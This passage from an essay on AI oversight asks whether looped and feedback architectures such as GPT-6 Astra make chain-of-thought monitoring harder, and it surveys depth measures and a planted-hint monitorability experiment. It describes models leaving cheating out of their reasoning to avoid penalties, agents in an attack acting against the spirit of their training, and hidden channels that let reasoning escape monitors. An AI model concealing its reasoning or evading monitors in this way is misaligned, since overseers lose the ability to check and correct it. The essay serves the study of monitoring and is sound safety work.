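- **Scale:** Frosst and colleagues compared images pixel by pixel, and they note that this breaks down for more complex photographs, where two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel.
- **False alarms:** at a 5% rate, a system that handles a million ordinary images a day would raise 50,000 false alarms.
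- **Adaptation:** a network that keeps learning can get used to the problem. Cardoni and Leroux (2026), in *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting*, trained a predictive-coding network to forecast the next frame of a moving digit. Its error rose when the digit suddenly changed direction, but it also rose whenever the digit bounced off a wall in the normal way. With their new training method, the network soon learned the changed movement and treated it as normal.

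The alarm also doesn't need a feedback loop. Frosst and colleagues got good results by attaching the redrawing network to an ordinary feedforward classifier, and the redrawn image never influenced the classifier's answer.

Extending the idea to the inside of a network is more speculative. *Hierarchical Predictive Coding Models in a Deep-Learning Framework* (2020) reports a hypothesis that errors in the higher layers of PredNet, a video-prediction network, could reveal anomalies. Higher layers represent larger patterns, so their errors might show that a scene makes no sense even if each patch of it looks normal. However, *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021) cautions that units that carry prediction errors do not necessarily signal surprise in the everyday sense. Even a perfect surprise signal would not measure harm, because an AI agent that carries out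 a harmful plan exactly as it intended might produce very little prediction error.

### A stable state as a description of the goal

Many predictive-coding networks come with a formula for what they are trying to reach. The energy of such a network is half the sum of its squared prediction errors, and the network adjusts its states until the energy stops falling. The three-layer example from earlier has activity x at the bottom, a middle state r that predicts 2r for the layer below, and a top layer that predicts r = 4. Its energy is

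> E = ½ [(x − 2r)² + (r − 4)²]

For x = 10, the energy falls from 8.5 at r = 3 to 0.4 at r = 4.8, where the network comes to rest. For x = 20, the network comes to rest at r = 8.8, but the energy there is still 14.4 because no value of r fits both the input and the expectation. The disagreement between the middle and top layers accounts for 11.5 of this, so an observer can also use the formula to see where most of the conflict lies.

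The resting state in this example is an attractor, so the network returns to it after a small disturbance. Training reduces an ordinary feedforward network's loss, but a single forward pass doesn't have to lower any comparable quantity. The feedback network is appealing for oversight because people could check whether a computation has finished and state in one line what it was minimising.

The mathematics is sound, but the claim that it leads to better oversight is conjecture. Low energy means that the network's activity matches its learned predictions, which may be wrong. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024), a network lowers its energy by changing a manipulated image until a separate classifier labels it correctly. Because this process moves the image towards what the network has learned to predict, it could also remove a real anomaly.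 A "goal" in this sense is only the end point of a calculation, so an agent's network could reach an energy minimum at every step while the agent pursued an aim that its developers never intended.

The argument also doesn't automatically apply to language models with loops. Developers usually train these to predict text, without building in an energy function, so a loop may have no simple quantity that falls from one round to the next. Researchers can still look for fixed points, but they have to do so in each trained model.

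### Borrowing from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have spent decades studying networks with many loops. One of their methods treats the whole network's activity as a point moving through a space of possible states. They look for places where the point comes to rest and for conditions under which a small change sends it somewhere else. Mineault and colleagues write that recurrence makes this analysis easier, and that transformers can't naturally be described this way. They therefore recommend studying models that suit the existing tools, including state-space models, which carry a running state from one token to the next. Looped transformers and models with latent feedback also have states that develop step by step, so the tools might suit them too.

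They concede that much of neuroscience's toolkit exists to cope with noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem AI researchers don't have, and that interpretability researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas.

One objection is that neuroscientists haven't explained the brain. The roadmap cites Olshausen and Field's estimate that neuroscientists still don't know what 85% of the primary visual cortex does, although it is one of the best-understood areas. One of the roadmap's contributors admits in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* that the aspects of cognition most relevant to safety are poorly understood, including why people resist adversarial images. Proponents can answer that much of the difficulty has come from lack of access. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and activation, replace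 any of them and repeat the experiment, which is a good reason to expect the tools to work better on machines than on brains. But researchers have the same access to feedforward networks, so this doesn't show that feedback loops make a system easier to understand.

In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues go further and propose cognitive architectures, which are formal theories of how a mind represents information, reasons and acts. In computer form, these consist of separate modules with clear interfaces, and they argue that people could inspect and verify each module independently. They want to train models on large collections of human behaviour and have the models write readable programs that explain how people solve a task. The proposal is still a plan for research, and experts have so far built most such architectures by hand for narrow tasks.

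Modularity can also conflict with feedback, because testing one layer alone can give the wrong answer when higher layers influence its state. The argument for cognitive architectures therefore supports brain-like modules more than brain-like feedback.

### From small vision networks to language models

Most of the artificial networks behind these arguments are small and process images. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) states that its models are at an early stage and don't perform as well as classic methods. Proponents can point out that the brain is a very large system that relies on feedback, and that Choksi and colleagues added predictive feedback to full-sized image classifiers. They could also attribute the performance gap to the much greater effort engineers have put into feedforward designs.

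The difference in the type of feedback is a harder objection to answer. Latent feedback doesn't have to predict the activity of the lower layers, so it produces no layer-by-layer error to monitor. To get the benefits claimed here, developers would have to train the descending connections to make predictions and accept any loss in performance. Language models already provide a simple measure of surprise without such feedback, because their output probabilities show when a text continues in a way the model gave a low probability. Predictive feedback could add similar signals inside the network, but it is still conjecture that these would expose a model's plans.

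## The case that feedback matters less than capability and training

A third position gives less weight to feedback connections. Its supporters argue that overseers should worry about how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, how developers trained it, and what they rewarded. Feedback can help a model work out more this way, but so can better data or a larger network, so on this view adding a few feedback loops is no more alarming than either.

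GPT-6 Astra is the main test case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Press reports had just drawn attention to Astra's looped design, but OpenAI's researchers attributed the change to other causes.

### Why OpenAI's researchers don't blame the loops

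OpenAI's approach to monitoring depends on leaving the chain of thought ungraded in training. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from three days after the release, warned that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less. He gave three reasons:

1. Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line between graded and ungraded text.
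2. Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

All three would apply to an ordinary transformer. But the essay includes no measurement of how much each contributed, and the third could partly depend on architecture, because looping is itself a way to get more out of pretraining. Raschka describes experiments in which looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. If loops helped Astra do more without writing, then the model did become smarter, but the loops also contributed to the decline. Raschka suspects, though, that training methods and data improved Astra's performance far more than any looping did. When he wrote, OpenAI hadn't confirmed that Astra used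 loops.

Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, wrote that OpenAI believed the drop with Astra came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture changes or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He noted that models' control over their chains of thought had risen along with their ability without written reasoning across a few generations. That fits his explanation, but a few generations are a small sample, and much else changed between them.

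These researchers were already worried about causes other than architecture before Astra. In his November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak pointed out that monitoring worked partly because models struggled to suppress information even when told to. That weakness can disappear without any change in architecture. Only one of the four threats he named was a shift to latent reasoning. The others were a drift away from readable English, training pressure on the reasoning text, and indirect effects of training. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper Pachocki co-wrote, Guan, Wang and colleagues likewise warned that monitorability might not survive changes in training procedures or data, or even continued scaling.

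### How rewards can change what a model writes

Suppose a model has learned to cheat on coding tests and its written reasoning shows this. If a grader reads the reasoning and deducts points for cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. The grader gives both the same score, so training may produce either. The same architecture could therefore yield a model that is easy to monitor or hard to monitor.

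OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought in this way, and its investigation concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected the models' monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing. The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. Grading the text could plausibly make models less monitorable, but this case suggests that the damage is limited when there is little such grading.

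Rewards also affect what a model does. Pachocki says that in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. He argues that rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covers. A second method builds on examples of good behaviour in the pretraining data. It can fail if the model later comes under pressure to achieve very hard objectives, because the model may learn to bend its good principles to fit them. Both weaknesses could occur in a network with or without loops.

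### A few loops as a few more layers

A model with 32 layers run twice has the same depth of computation between two written tokens as a model with 64 layers run once. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* therefore sees no inherent reason why the looped version would be harder to monitor, and guesses that it would be slightly easier because the shared weights restrict what the model can compute.

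Developers have long made models deeper, and safety researchers didn't set a number of layers beyond which a model's thinking became unreadable. If Pachocki is right that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the third position implies that Astra deserves the same scrutiny as any other model of that depth. An AI researcher who posts as xuan compared the likely effect to stacking more layers, and said she would worry more if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 forward passes per token.

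Raschka makes a similar argument about the length of written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller than Sol and uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, but he doubts that anyone is strongly concerned that Sol is much less interpretable. He compares Sol to a well-prepared student who needs less scrap paper in an exam. In an earlier article, he granted that more loops could move some reasoning out of the text, but said a larger model would have the same effect.

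The comparison with layers also has some technical support. A transformer's blocks all add to the same running state, so they read and write the same kind of representation. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) uses this shared representation to convert pretrained models into looped ones with some further training.

But loops and extra layers have somewhat different effects. Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved performance on multi-step maths problems but left the amount of stored information nearly unchanged. Extra layers bring new weights, which can store more facts as well as support more reasoning. If a looped model and an ordinary model have the same test scores, the looped one may therefore get more of its ability from the hidden reasoning that worries the critics.

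Equivalence isn't reassuring in itself, either. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, reported that the experts he asked about the theory of circuits agreed that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. A limit in the hundreds, he wrote, is "a fake bound". An ordinary model with hundreds of layers would then be a problem too, which supports the view that loops aren't special but doesn't show that Astra is safe.

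### Byrnes on what trains the learner

Another version of this position comes from research on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two interacting systems. Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, explains Byrnes's theory in Asterisk.

The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts out with little useful knowledge and learns to model the world and plan actions. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the rewards and other training signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Marblestone points out that people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. They learn different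 behaviors because their steering subsystems reward different things.

The theory has to explain how innate circuits can respond to ideas that didn't exist when they evolved. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels shame, but no gene could specify "admired colleague". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as laughter. Each assessor strengthens its connections to whichever neurons help it predict its signal. A baby laughs at tickling, which combines mild signs of danger with safety. Over time, the laughter assessor learns to recognise the same combination in more abstract situations, so jokes can also trigger the innate laughter response.

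For AI, the decisive task would be to design a steering system that produces motives to help people. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored the choice of training signals far too little.

He doesn't discuss in the article whether connections within the learning subsystem run up, down or both ways, and he reports no view from Byrnes on the question. The theory therefore supports the third position only indirectly, by placing the central safety problem elsewhere. Its rewards are "feedback" in the everyday sense, but they change what the system learns, whereas the descending connections in a predictive-coding network change what the network computes from the current input.

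The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A large share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the steering subsystem, as one would expect if evolution had stored detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send different signals to different parts of a learning centre. But Marblestone stresses that nobody has worked out the details of Byrnes's proposals or come close to confirming them. Byrnes also expects AGI to come from continuously learning, brain-like systems rather than language models. If he is wrong about that, Marblestone writes, the theory has little bearing on AI safety.

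Even if rewards determine a system's motives, people still have to find out which motives the rewards produced. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, so the ability to check the results is arguably more important than the training methods. Top-down feedback could still matter a great deal if it made those checks harder.

### OpenAI's interest and the size of the drop

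OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing the decline to general progress, because every developer would then face the same problem. If loops caused it, the company chose an architecture that weakened its own main safety check. Outsiders can't examine Astra's weights or run it with different numbers of loops, so they depend on OpenAI for much of the evidence.

But several facts suggest that the explanation is not just an excuse. OpenAI itself reported the decline, and Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out. The explanation is also uncomfortable for OpenAI, because a company can remove loops from its next model but can hardly stop making models more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called a decline caused purely by capability the worst case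 and said everyone should hope that OpenAI was wrong.

Mowshowitz doubted that capability alone could explain a drop of this size. From Astra's general ability, he expected it to solve, without writing any reasoning, competition problems that take people five to nine minutes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Mowshowitz also noted that Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought during training, whereas OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good results, made models worse at this.

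This objection works well against Korbak's emphasis on intelligence, but less well against the third position as a whole. Mowshowitz listed loops as one possible cause of the unexplained part, alongside accidental pressure on the chain of thought and other changes in training. He also mentioned that recent training data may contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought, so a model could learn that someone is reading its own. If training explains that part, it matters more than OpenAI suggested, and architecture may still matter little.

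### Where the comparison with layers fails

Loops reuse the same weights, so a looped model can become much deeper without getting any larger. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a looped model is no more dangerous than a model of the same depth without loops, but that looped models are still more worrying in general because somebody is much more likely to build a very deep one.

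A developer could also train a model mostly with few loops and run it with many. The research model by Geiping and colleagues used 64 loops effectively, although it was rarely trained with that many. Latent feedback undermines the comparison more completely because it removes the limit on hidden computation.

It is less clear whether many loops are worthwhile. Nanbeige uses two because a third brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad. If he is right, the third position may hold for Astra but not for its successors.

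Researchers also disagree about what to do if monitoring will eventually fail anyway as models become more capable. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the readable chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that companies shouldn't coordinate around preserving it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Shavit's reply holds even if feedback is a minor cause of the decline, as long as developers can avoid feedback without giving up too much.

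### Observations that would separate the two positions

The most direct test would compare two models with the same data, rewards and total depth, one with loops and the other with separate layers. If the looped model left more of the relevant reasoning out of its text, the loops themselves would matter. Matching the models only on capability would be less informative, because loops may be part of what makes a model capable.

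Varying the number of loops in one model would test the critics' fear of gradual escalation. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little more training, and whether it would then perform much better. He also asked whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next training run. His concern would be justified if each added loop greatly increased what the model could hide, even if today's setting is harmless. If the gains stopped after a few loops, comparing loops to layers would still be reasonable.

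Researchers could test Pachocki's explanation on other companies' models, without depending on OpenAI. His explanation implies that equally capable models without loops will also become harder to monitor. If they stayed as easy to monitor as Sol, that would be evidence against it, unless their training differed in ways that protected the text.

A change in training could give more conclusive evidence. Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will make chains of thought more informative again. If OpenAI achieved this and kept the loops, that would be strong evidence that the loops weren't the main cause of the decline. If monitorability recovered only in a version without loops, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view that they were.

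## How much unwritten reasoning feedback allows

Researchers in this dispute have so far mostly measured hidden reasoning in layers, a rough unit. An attention layer performs more operations in sequence than a simple linear one, and it is unclear whether the rescaling between layers should count as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. The underlying idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem requires.

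### Turning a network into a circuit

The analyst first breaks the network into a circuit, which is made of gates that perform very simple operations and wires that each carry one number from gate to gate. Information moves only forwards in a circuit, so the analyst has to unroll any loop beforehand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function that is smooth, or made of smooth pieces, to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

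Gates that work in parallel count as one step of depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A wide network can therefore do a lot of work at little depth. Depth suits the argument about text, which concerns reasoning where each step needs the result of the one before. Under widely believed assumptions, shallow circuits of feasible size can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, including a standard form of planning.

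Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. It also limits the circuit's size, because a huge table of the right output for every possible input would make even a very long computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible. But the depth of any circuit that computes the function within the size limit is an upper bound on the true depth, and all published figures are upper bounds of this kind.

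Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
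- The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The upper bound on the network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If each hidden layer were 250 times as wide, with 1,000 units, each sum would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the bound would rise to 25, less than three times its current value.

To apply this to a language model, the analyst treats the computation of a whole answer as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token, and marks some points in it as readable. The prompt and the final answer always count as readable, and in an ordinary model each token of the chain of thought does too. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. If the small network above fed its output back into its input and ran ten times, the bound would be 90 if nobody could read the outputs in between, but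 would stay at 9 if people could read each one.

### Results for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. In the other four it covers the whole text, and each takes 181 steps at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Another 48 steps go on converting the token into numbers at the bottom and scoring the possible next tokens at the top:

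> 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, has a bound of 11,662. It has about 27 times as many parameters as the small model but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less. Doubling it adds 8 steps to the small model, because a sum over twice as many tokens takes one more step, and each of the four full-attention layers contains two such sums.

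Calculating a bound by hand can take hours, so the researchers also published a program that does it in seconds. The program's bounds for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some ways of combining steps.

### Why the return route matters

In an ordinary transformer, attention carries information to later tokens only by moving it up a layer, so a hidden path ends after at most L steps, where L is the number of layers.

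In a recurrent network where each layer passes its state to itself at the next token, a path can also move right without moving up. Over T tokens, it can take L steps up and T steps right, for a total of L + T. If the top layer's state feeds into the bottom layer at the next token, the path can go through every layer again at each token, which allows L × T steps.

The table shows how depth grows in each design, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. D is the number of values in a hidden state. The last column leaves out the logarithms and counts layer-steps, each of which is one layer's work on one token.

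| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | 24 layers, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 24 layer-steps |
| Recurrent network over time | (L + T) × log D | About 1,024 |
| Continuous latent chain of thought, such as Coconut | L × T × (log T + log D) | 24,000 |
| Persistent opaque memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | No limit |

In the third row, T in the first factor counts only the hidden reasoning steps. The model in the last row stores hidden states between conversations. It can read a stored state, work on it and store the result, so a single stored state could be the product of arbitrarily many hidden reasoning steps.

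The second and third rows are the most informative about top-down feedback. A connection from a layer to itself adds the length of the text to the depth, while a connection from the top layer to the bottom one multiplies the two. Critics of feedback therefore have good reason to worry more about top-down connections than about recurrence in general.

Looped transformers fall between these cases. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) explains that if the whole stack repeats, the effective depth is the number of layers times the number of loops. The larger of ByteDance's Ouro models has 48 layers and normally loops four times, which gives an effective depth of 192, or 384 with eight loops. The count restarts after each written token, so these figures don't grow with the length of the answer.

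Latent feedback has no such reset. The full-bandwidth transformer by Wang and colleagues has 24 layers, so its longest hidden chain without feedback is 24 layer-steps. With feedback, the chain can reach 384 layer-steps after 16 tokens, matching the eight-loop Ouro model, and 24,000 after 1,000 tokens.

The limit for looped models holds if each loop keeps its own attention memory, but Geiping and colleagues also describe a way to save memory by having loops share it. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) gives the example of a model that runs ten loops per token but has memory slots for only five. The sixth loop therefore overwrites the first loop's slot. At the next token, the first loop reads what the sixth loop left there and continues the hidden chain. Each token extends the chain by about five loops, so over 1,000 tokens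 it grows to about 5,000 loops, even though no single token gets more than ten. A company's statement about depth, such as Pachocki's about Astra, is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole answer.

Even with a fixed number of loops, a model's written text can be a poor guide to how much computation it did. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, proved that a looped transformer can simulate any computer program while writing down only some of the steps. With eight loops, it writes one token for every eight steps that the version without loops would write out, so 1,000 tokens could stand for 8,000 steps. They designed the network in the proof by hand, and conjecture that ordinary training might not easily produce this behaviour because it gives the model no examples of the unwritten steps.

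### Total depth and hidden depth

Wang and colleagues appear to contradict themselves about the latent feedback in their design. They write that it adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, meaning that depth grows with the text's length at the same rate as without it. But they also warn that it increases unwritten computation between chain-of-thought steps and so makes monitoring harder.

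Both statements are correct because they refer to different paths. Feedback doesn't change the total length of the chain, but it means the chain no longer has to pass through text. In the 24-layer model, the chain over 1,000 tokens is 24,000 layer-steps long with or without feedback, but feedback increases the longest hidden part from 24 layer-steps to 24,000.

The performance gains from latent feedback come from a better channel between tokens, since latent feedback, unlike extra loops, doesn't let a model carry out more steps in sequence per token. The same channel also makes the model harder to oversee.

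### How much the channel can carry

Depth describes how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but not how much information passes along it. By the earlier calculation, one token in Wang and colleagues' model can carry at most 16.6 bits, while the hidden state of 1,536 numbers could hold 24,576 bits, as much as about 1,480 tokens.

The real gap is probably smaller, since many of these numbers may vary together or differ too little for later layers to notice. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this:

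> capacity = d × log₂ B

Here d is the number of values that vary independently, and B is the number of levels a reader can tell apart in each. If only 100 of the 1,536 values were independent and each had four distinguishable levels, the state would hold 200 bits, still 12 times as much as a token.

Experiments have stored a lot of text in a single vector, though less than the theoretical maximum. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) adjusted input vectors until a language model could reproduce a given text from them. The best result was 1,568 tokens from one vector. The small model Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Each of its vectors contains 2,048 16-bit numbers, which could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens.

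But a vector that makes a model recite a text may not contain the text in a form that the model can reason with. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) presents evidence that such vectors can work by "brittle steering", for example by capturing the model's attention. The vectors also impaired the model's performance on other tasks, and performance recovered when the experimenters blocked the vectors' influence in the early layers. A model trained with feedback from the start may use its hidden states better. The experiments show only that the channel can carry a lot of information, and how much useful reasoning passes through it remains unknown.

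### Redwood's stricter definition of a readable step

The result of any such calculation depends on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this to the analyst. In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research proposed a fixed rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call their version NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A step counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

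1. The model learned to produce this output by imitating material that people understand. This includes text, code and images.
2. The output contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with a meaning assigned by people, such as a marker for the end of a text.
3. Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
4. Training doesn't send correction signals backwards through the step from later parts of the computation. Such signals could turn the output into whatever code is most useful to the next layer.

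The rule excludes Coconut's hidden states and the second channel of a full-bandwidth transformer. It also excludes "abstract" chains of thought, in which a model reasons with newly invented tokens. Each such token carries about as little information as a word, but nobody has given it a meaning, so it lengthens the hidden chain. Without the third condition, a developer could add a tool that turns each hidden state into a long passage of text and back again, and then claim that all the reasoning passes through English. If the text merely encoded the hidden state, a reader would learn no more from it than from the numbers in the hidden state.

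Ordinary post-training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't change NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way so that developers can calculate it before training begins. By contrast, measuring a model's monitorability or its ability without written reasoning requires a finished model.

They also changed the gates. Any operation on two 32-bit values counts as one step, which lets an analyst merge several of the steps in the earlier method. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the bound falls to

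> 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

compared with 4,490 before. The model is the same, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, with the same method for both.

For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

> L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Among models with public weights, it closely follows the number of layers. No such model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly. It has risen with about the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model needs 16 times as many to become twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing at their past rate, this would mean about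 22% more depth a year, or a doubling every three to four years.

Running an existing stack twice achieves the same doubling at once. Latent feedback adds much more depth. By the formula, the 24-layer model by Wang and colleagues, which has only 1 billion parameters, has an NLS depth of about 1,800 in a single pass. With feedback, after ten tokens it would exceed the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text. These comparisons support the critics' claim that feedback differs in scale from the usual growth of models. For a model with two loops, they also support the reply that the increase in depth is no larger than one developers would have made within a few years anyway.

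Two open models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that updates a running state, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning for monitoring. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth figure to a flaw in their measure. Each of the model's 61 layers runs a procedure of about 100 steps twice, just to rescale 16 numbers. This adds about 12,200 steps, but the procedure contains nothing the model has learned, so it could not contain a hidden plan.

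NLS depth also misses the risk that agents exchange hidden states directly, because such exchanges may add little depth. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in a group of models that communicate without readable tokens.

### Why a deep model need not reason deeply

An upper bound describes what a design permits, but a trained model may use very little of it. A test by Wang and colleagues provides evidence of this, although its purpose was to rebuild a model's memory from a saved text without regenerating the text token by token. They used four solutions to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens, and processed all positions in parallel. After three passes, the rebuilt memory differed from the original by about 1.2%, and the model's first choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions.

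Feedback over 420 tokens allows a hidden chain of about 10,000 layer-steps. Given the written text, three passes through the model's 24 layers, or 72 layer-steps, were almost enough to reproduce what it did. This suggests that the model made little use of long hidden chains. It was trained with at most three passes, so it had little opportunity to learn to use them. Reinforcement learning on whole answers might teach it to use them more.

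Bounds can also be too high because of coding details unrelated to a model's reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the automatic calculator on Google's newer Gemma 4 models and reports bounds of 21,235 for a model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for one with 31 billion. The smaller model sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and its code sorts the tokens so that each subnetwork can process its share together. This sorting only saves time, and the code later undoes it, but the calculator counts it as depth.

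Ability can grow without a matching increase in depth. MBaert gave OpenAI's models long lists of simple calculations and asked for the final value without any written working. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra still led every other model by about a factor of three in versions of the test that blocked the most obvious ones. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, most of the improvement must come from elsewhere, such as better use of the same depth. The test can't distinguish this from the possibility that the official depth figure describes a single token and Astra's hidden chain continues across tokens.

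### Who decides what is readable

For DiffusionGemma, a Google model from June 2026, the calculated depth of unwritten reasoning depends heavily on which steps count as readable. The model drafts a block of text all at once and revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current draft and an extra vector for every position. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 if nobody can read these intermediate states, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

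They favour the lower figure, because the model performed just as well when they reduced each vector to its eight most likely tokens. Redwood's rule produces the higher one, since training never tied the vectors to anything people understand. Both sides agree on how the model works but disagree on whether a successful translation is enough to make a hidden state readable, and calculating depth can't settle that.

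An overseer may also be able to read each of a model's states without seeing the reasoning that led from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft whose answer changes from 8 to 7 in a revision. The overseer can see the change but not the reason for it.

Redwood's rule can also err in the other direction. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, every token still counts as readable because the chain of thought started out as ordinary language. The model would keep its low NLS depth even after overseers could no longer understand its reasoning.

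## Whether models with feedback reveal less in their written reasoning

Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can get, but a trained model may stay well below the limit. Researchers can test whether feedback makes written reasoning less revealing by changing the amount of feedback in one model and keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues did this with ByteDance's looped Ouro models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. The Ouro models are small, and most of the dispute is about GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can run Astra with more or fewer loops.

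### An experiment with planted hints

Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. By default it sends each token through its layers four times, but users can change this number. Wang and colleagues ran both sizes with four, six and eight loops. They also tried the looped research model by Geiping and colleagues, but it rarely used the hints the test depends on.

Each question contained a hint. In five of the eight tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition that the model should take into account. The researchers asked each question with the hint alone, then with an instruction not to mention the hint, and then with a warning that a monitor would flag any mention of it. A second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether it mentioned and relied on the hint.

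A simple count of these verdicts would be misleading, because the model can answer some questions without help and then has no influence to report. The monitorability score allows for this:

> score = share of correct answers that the monitor flags ÷ share of correct answers due to the hint

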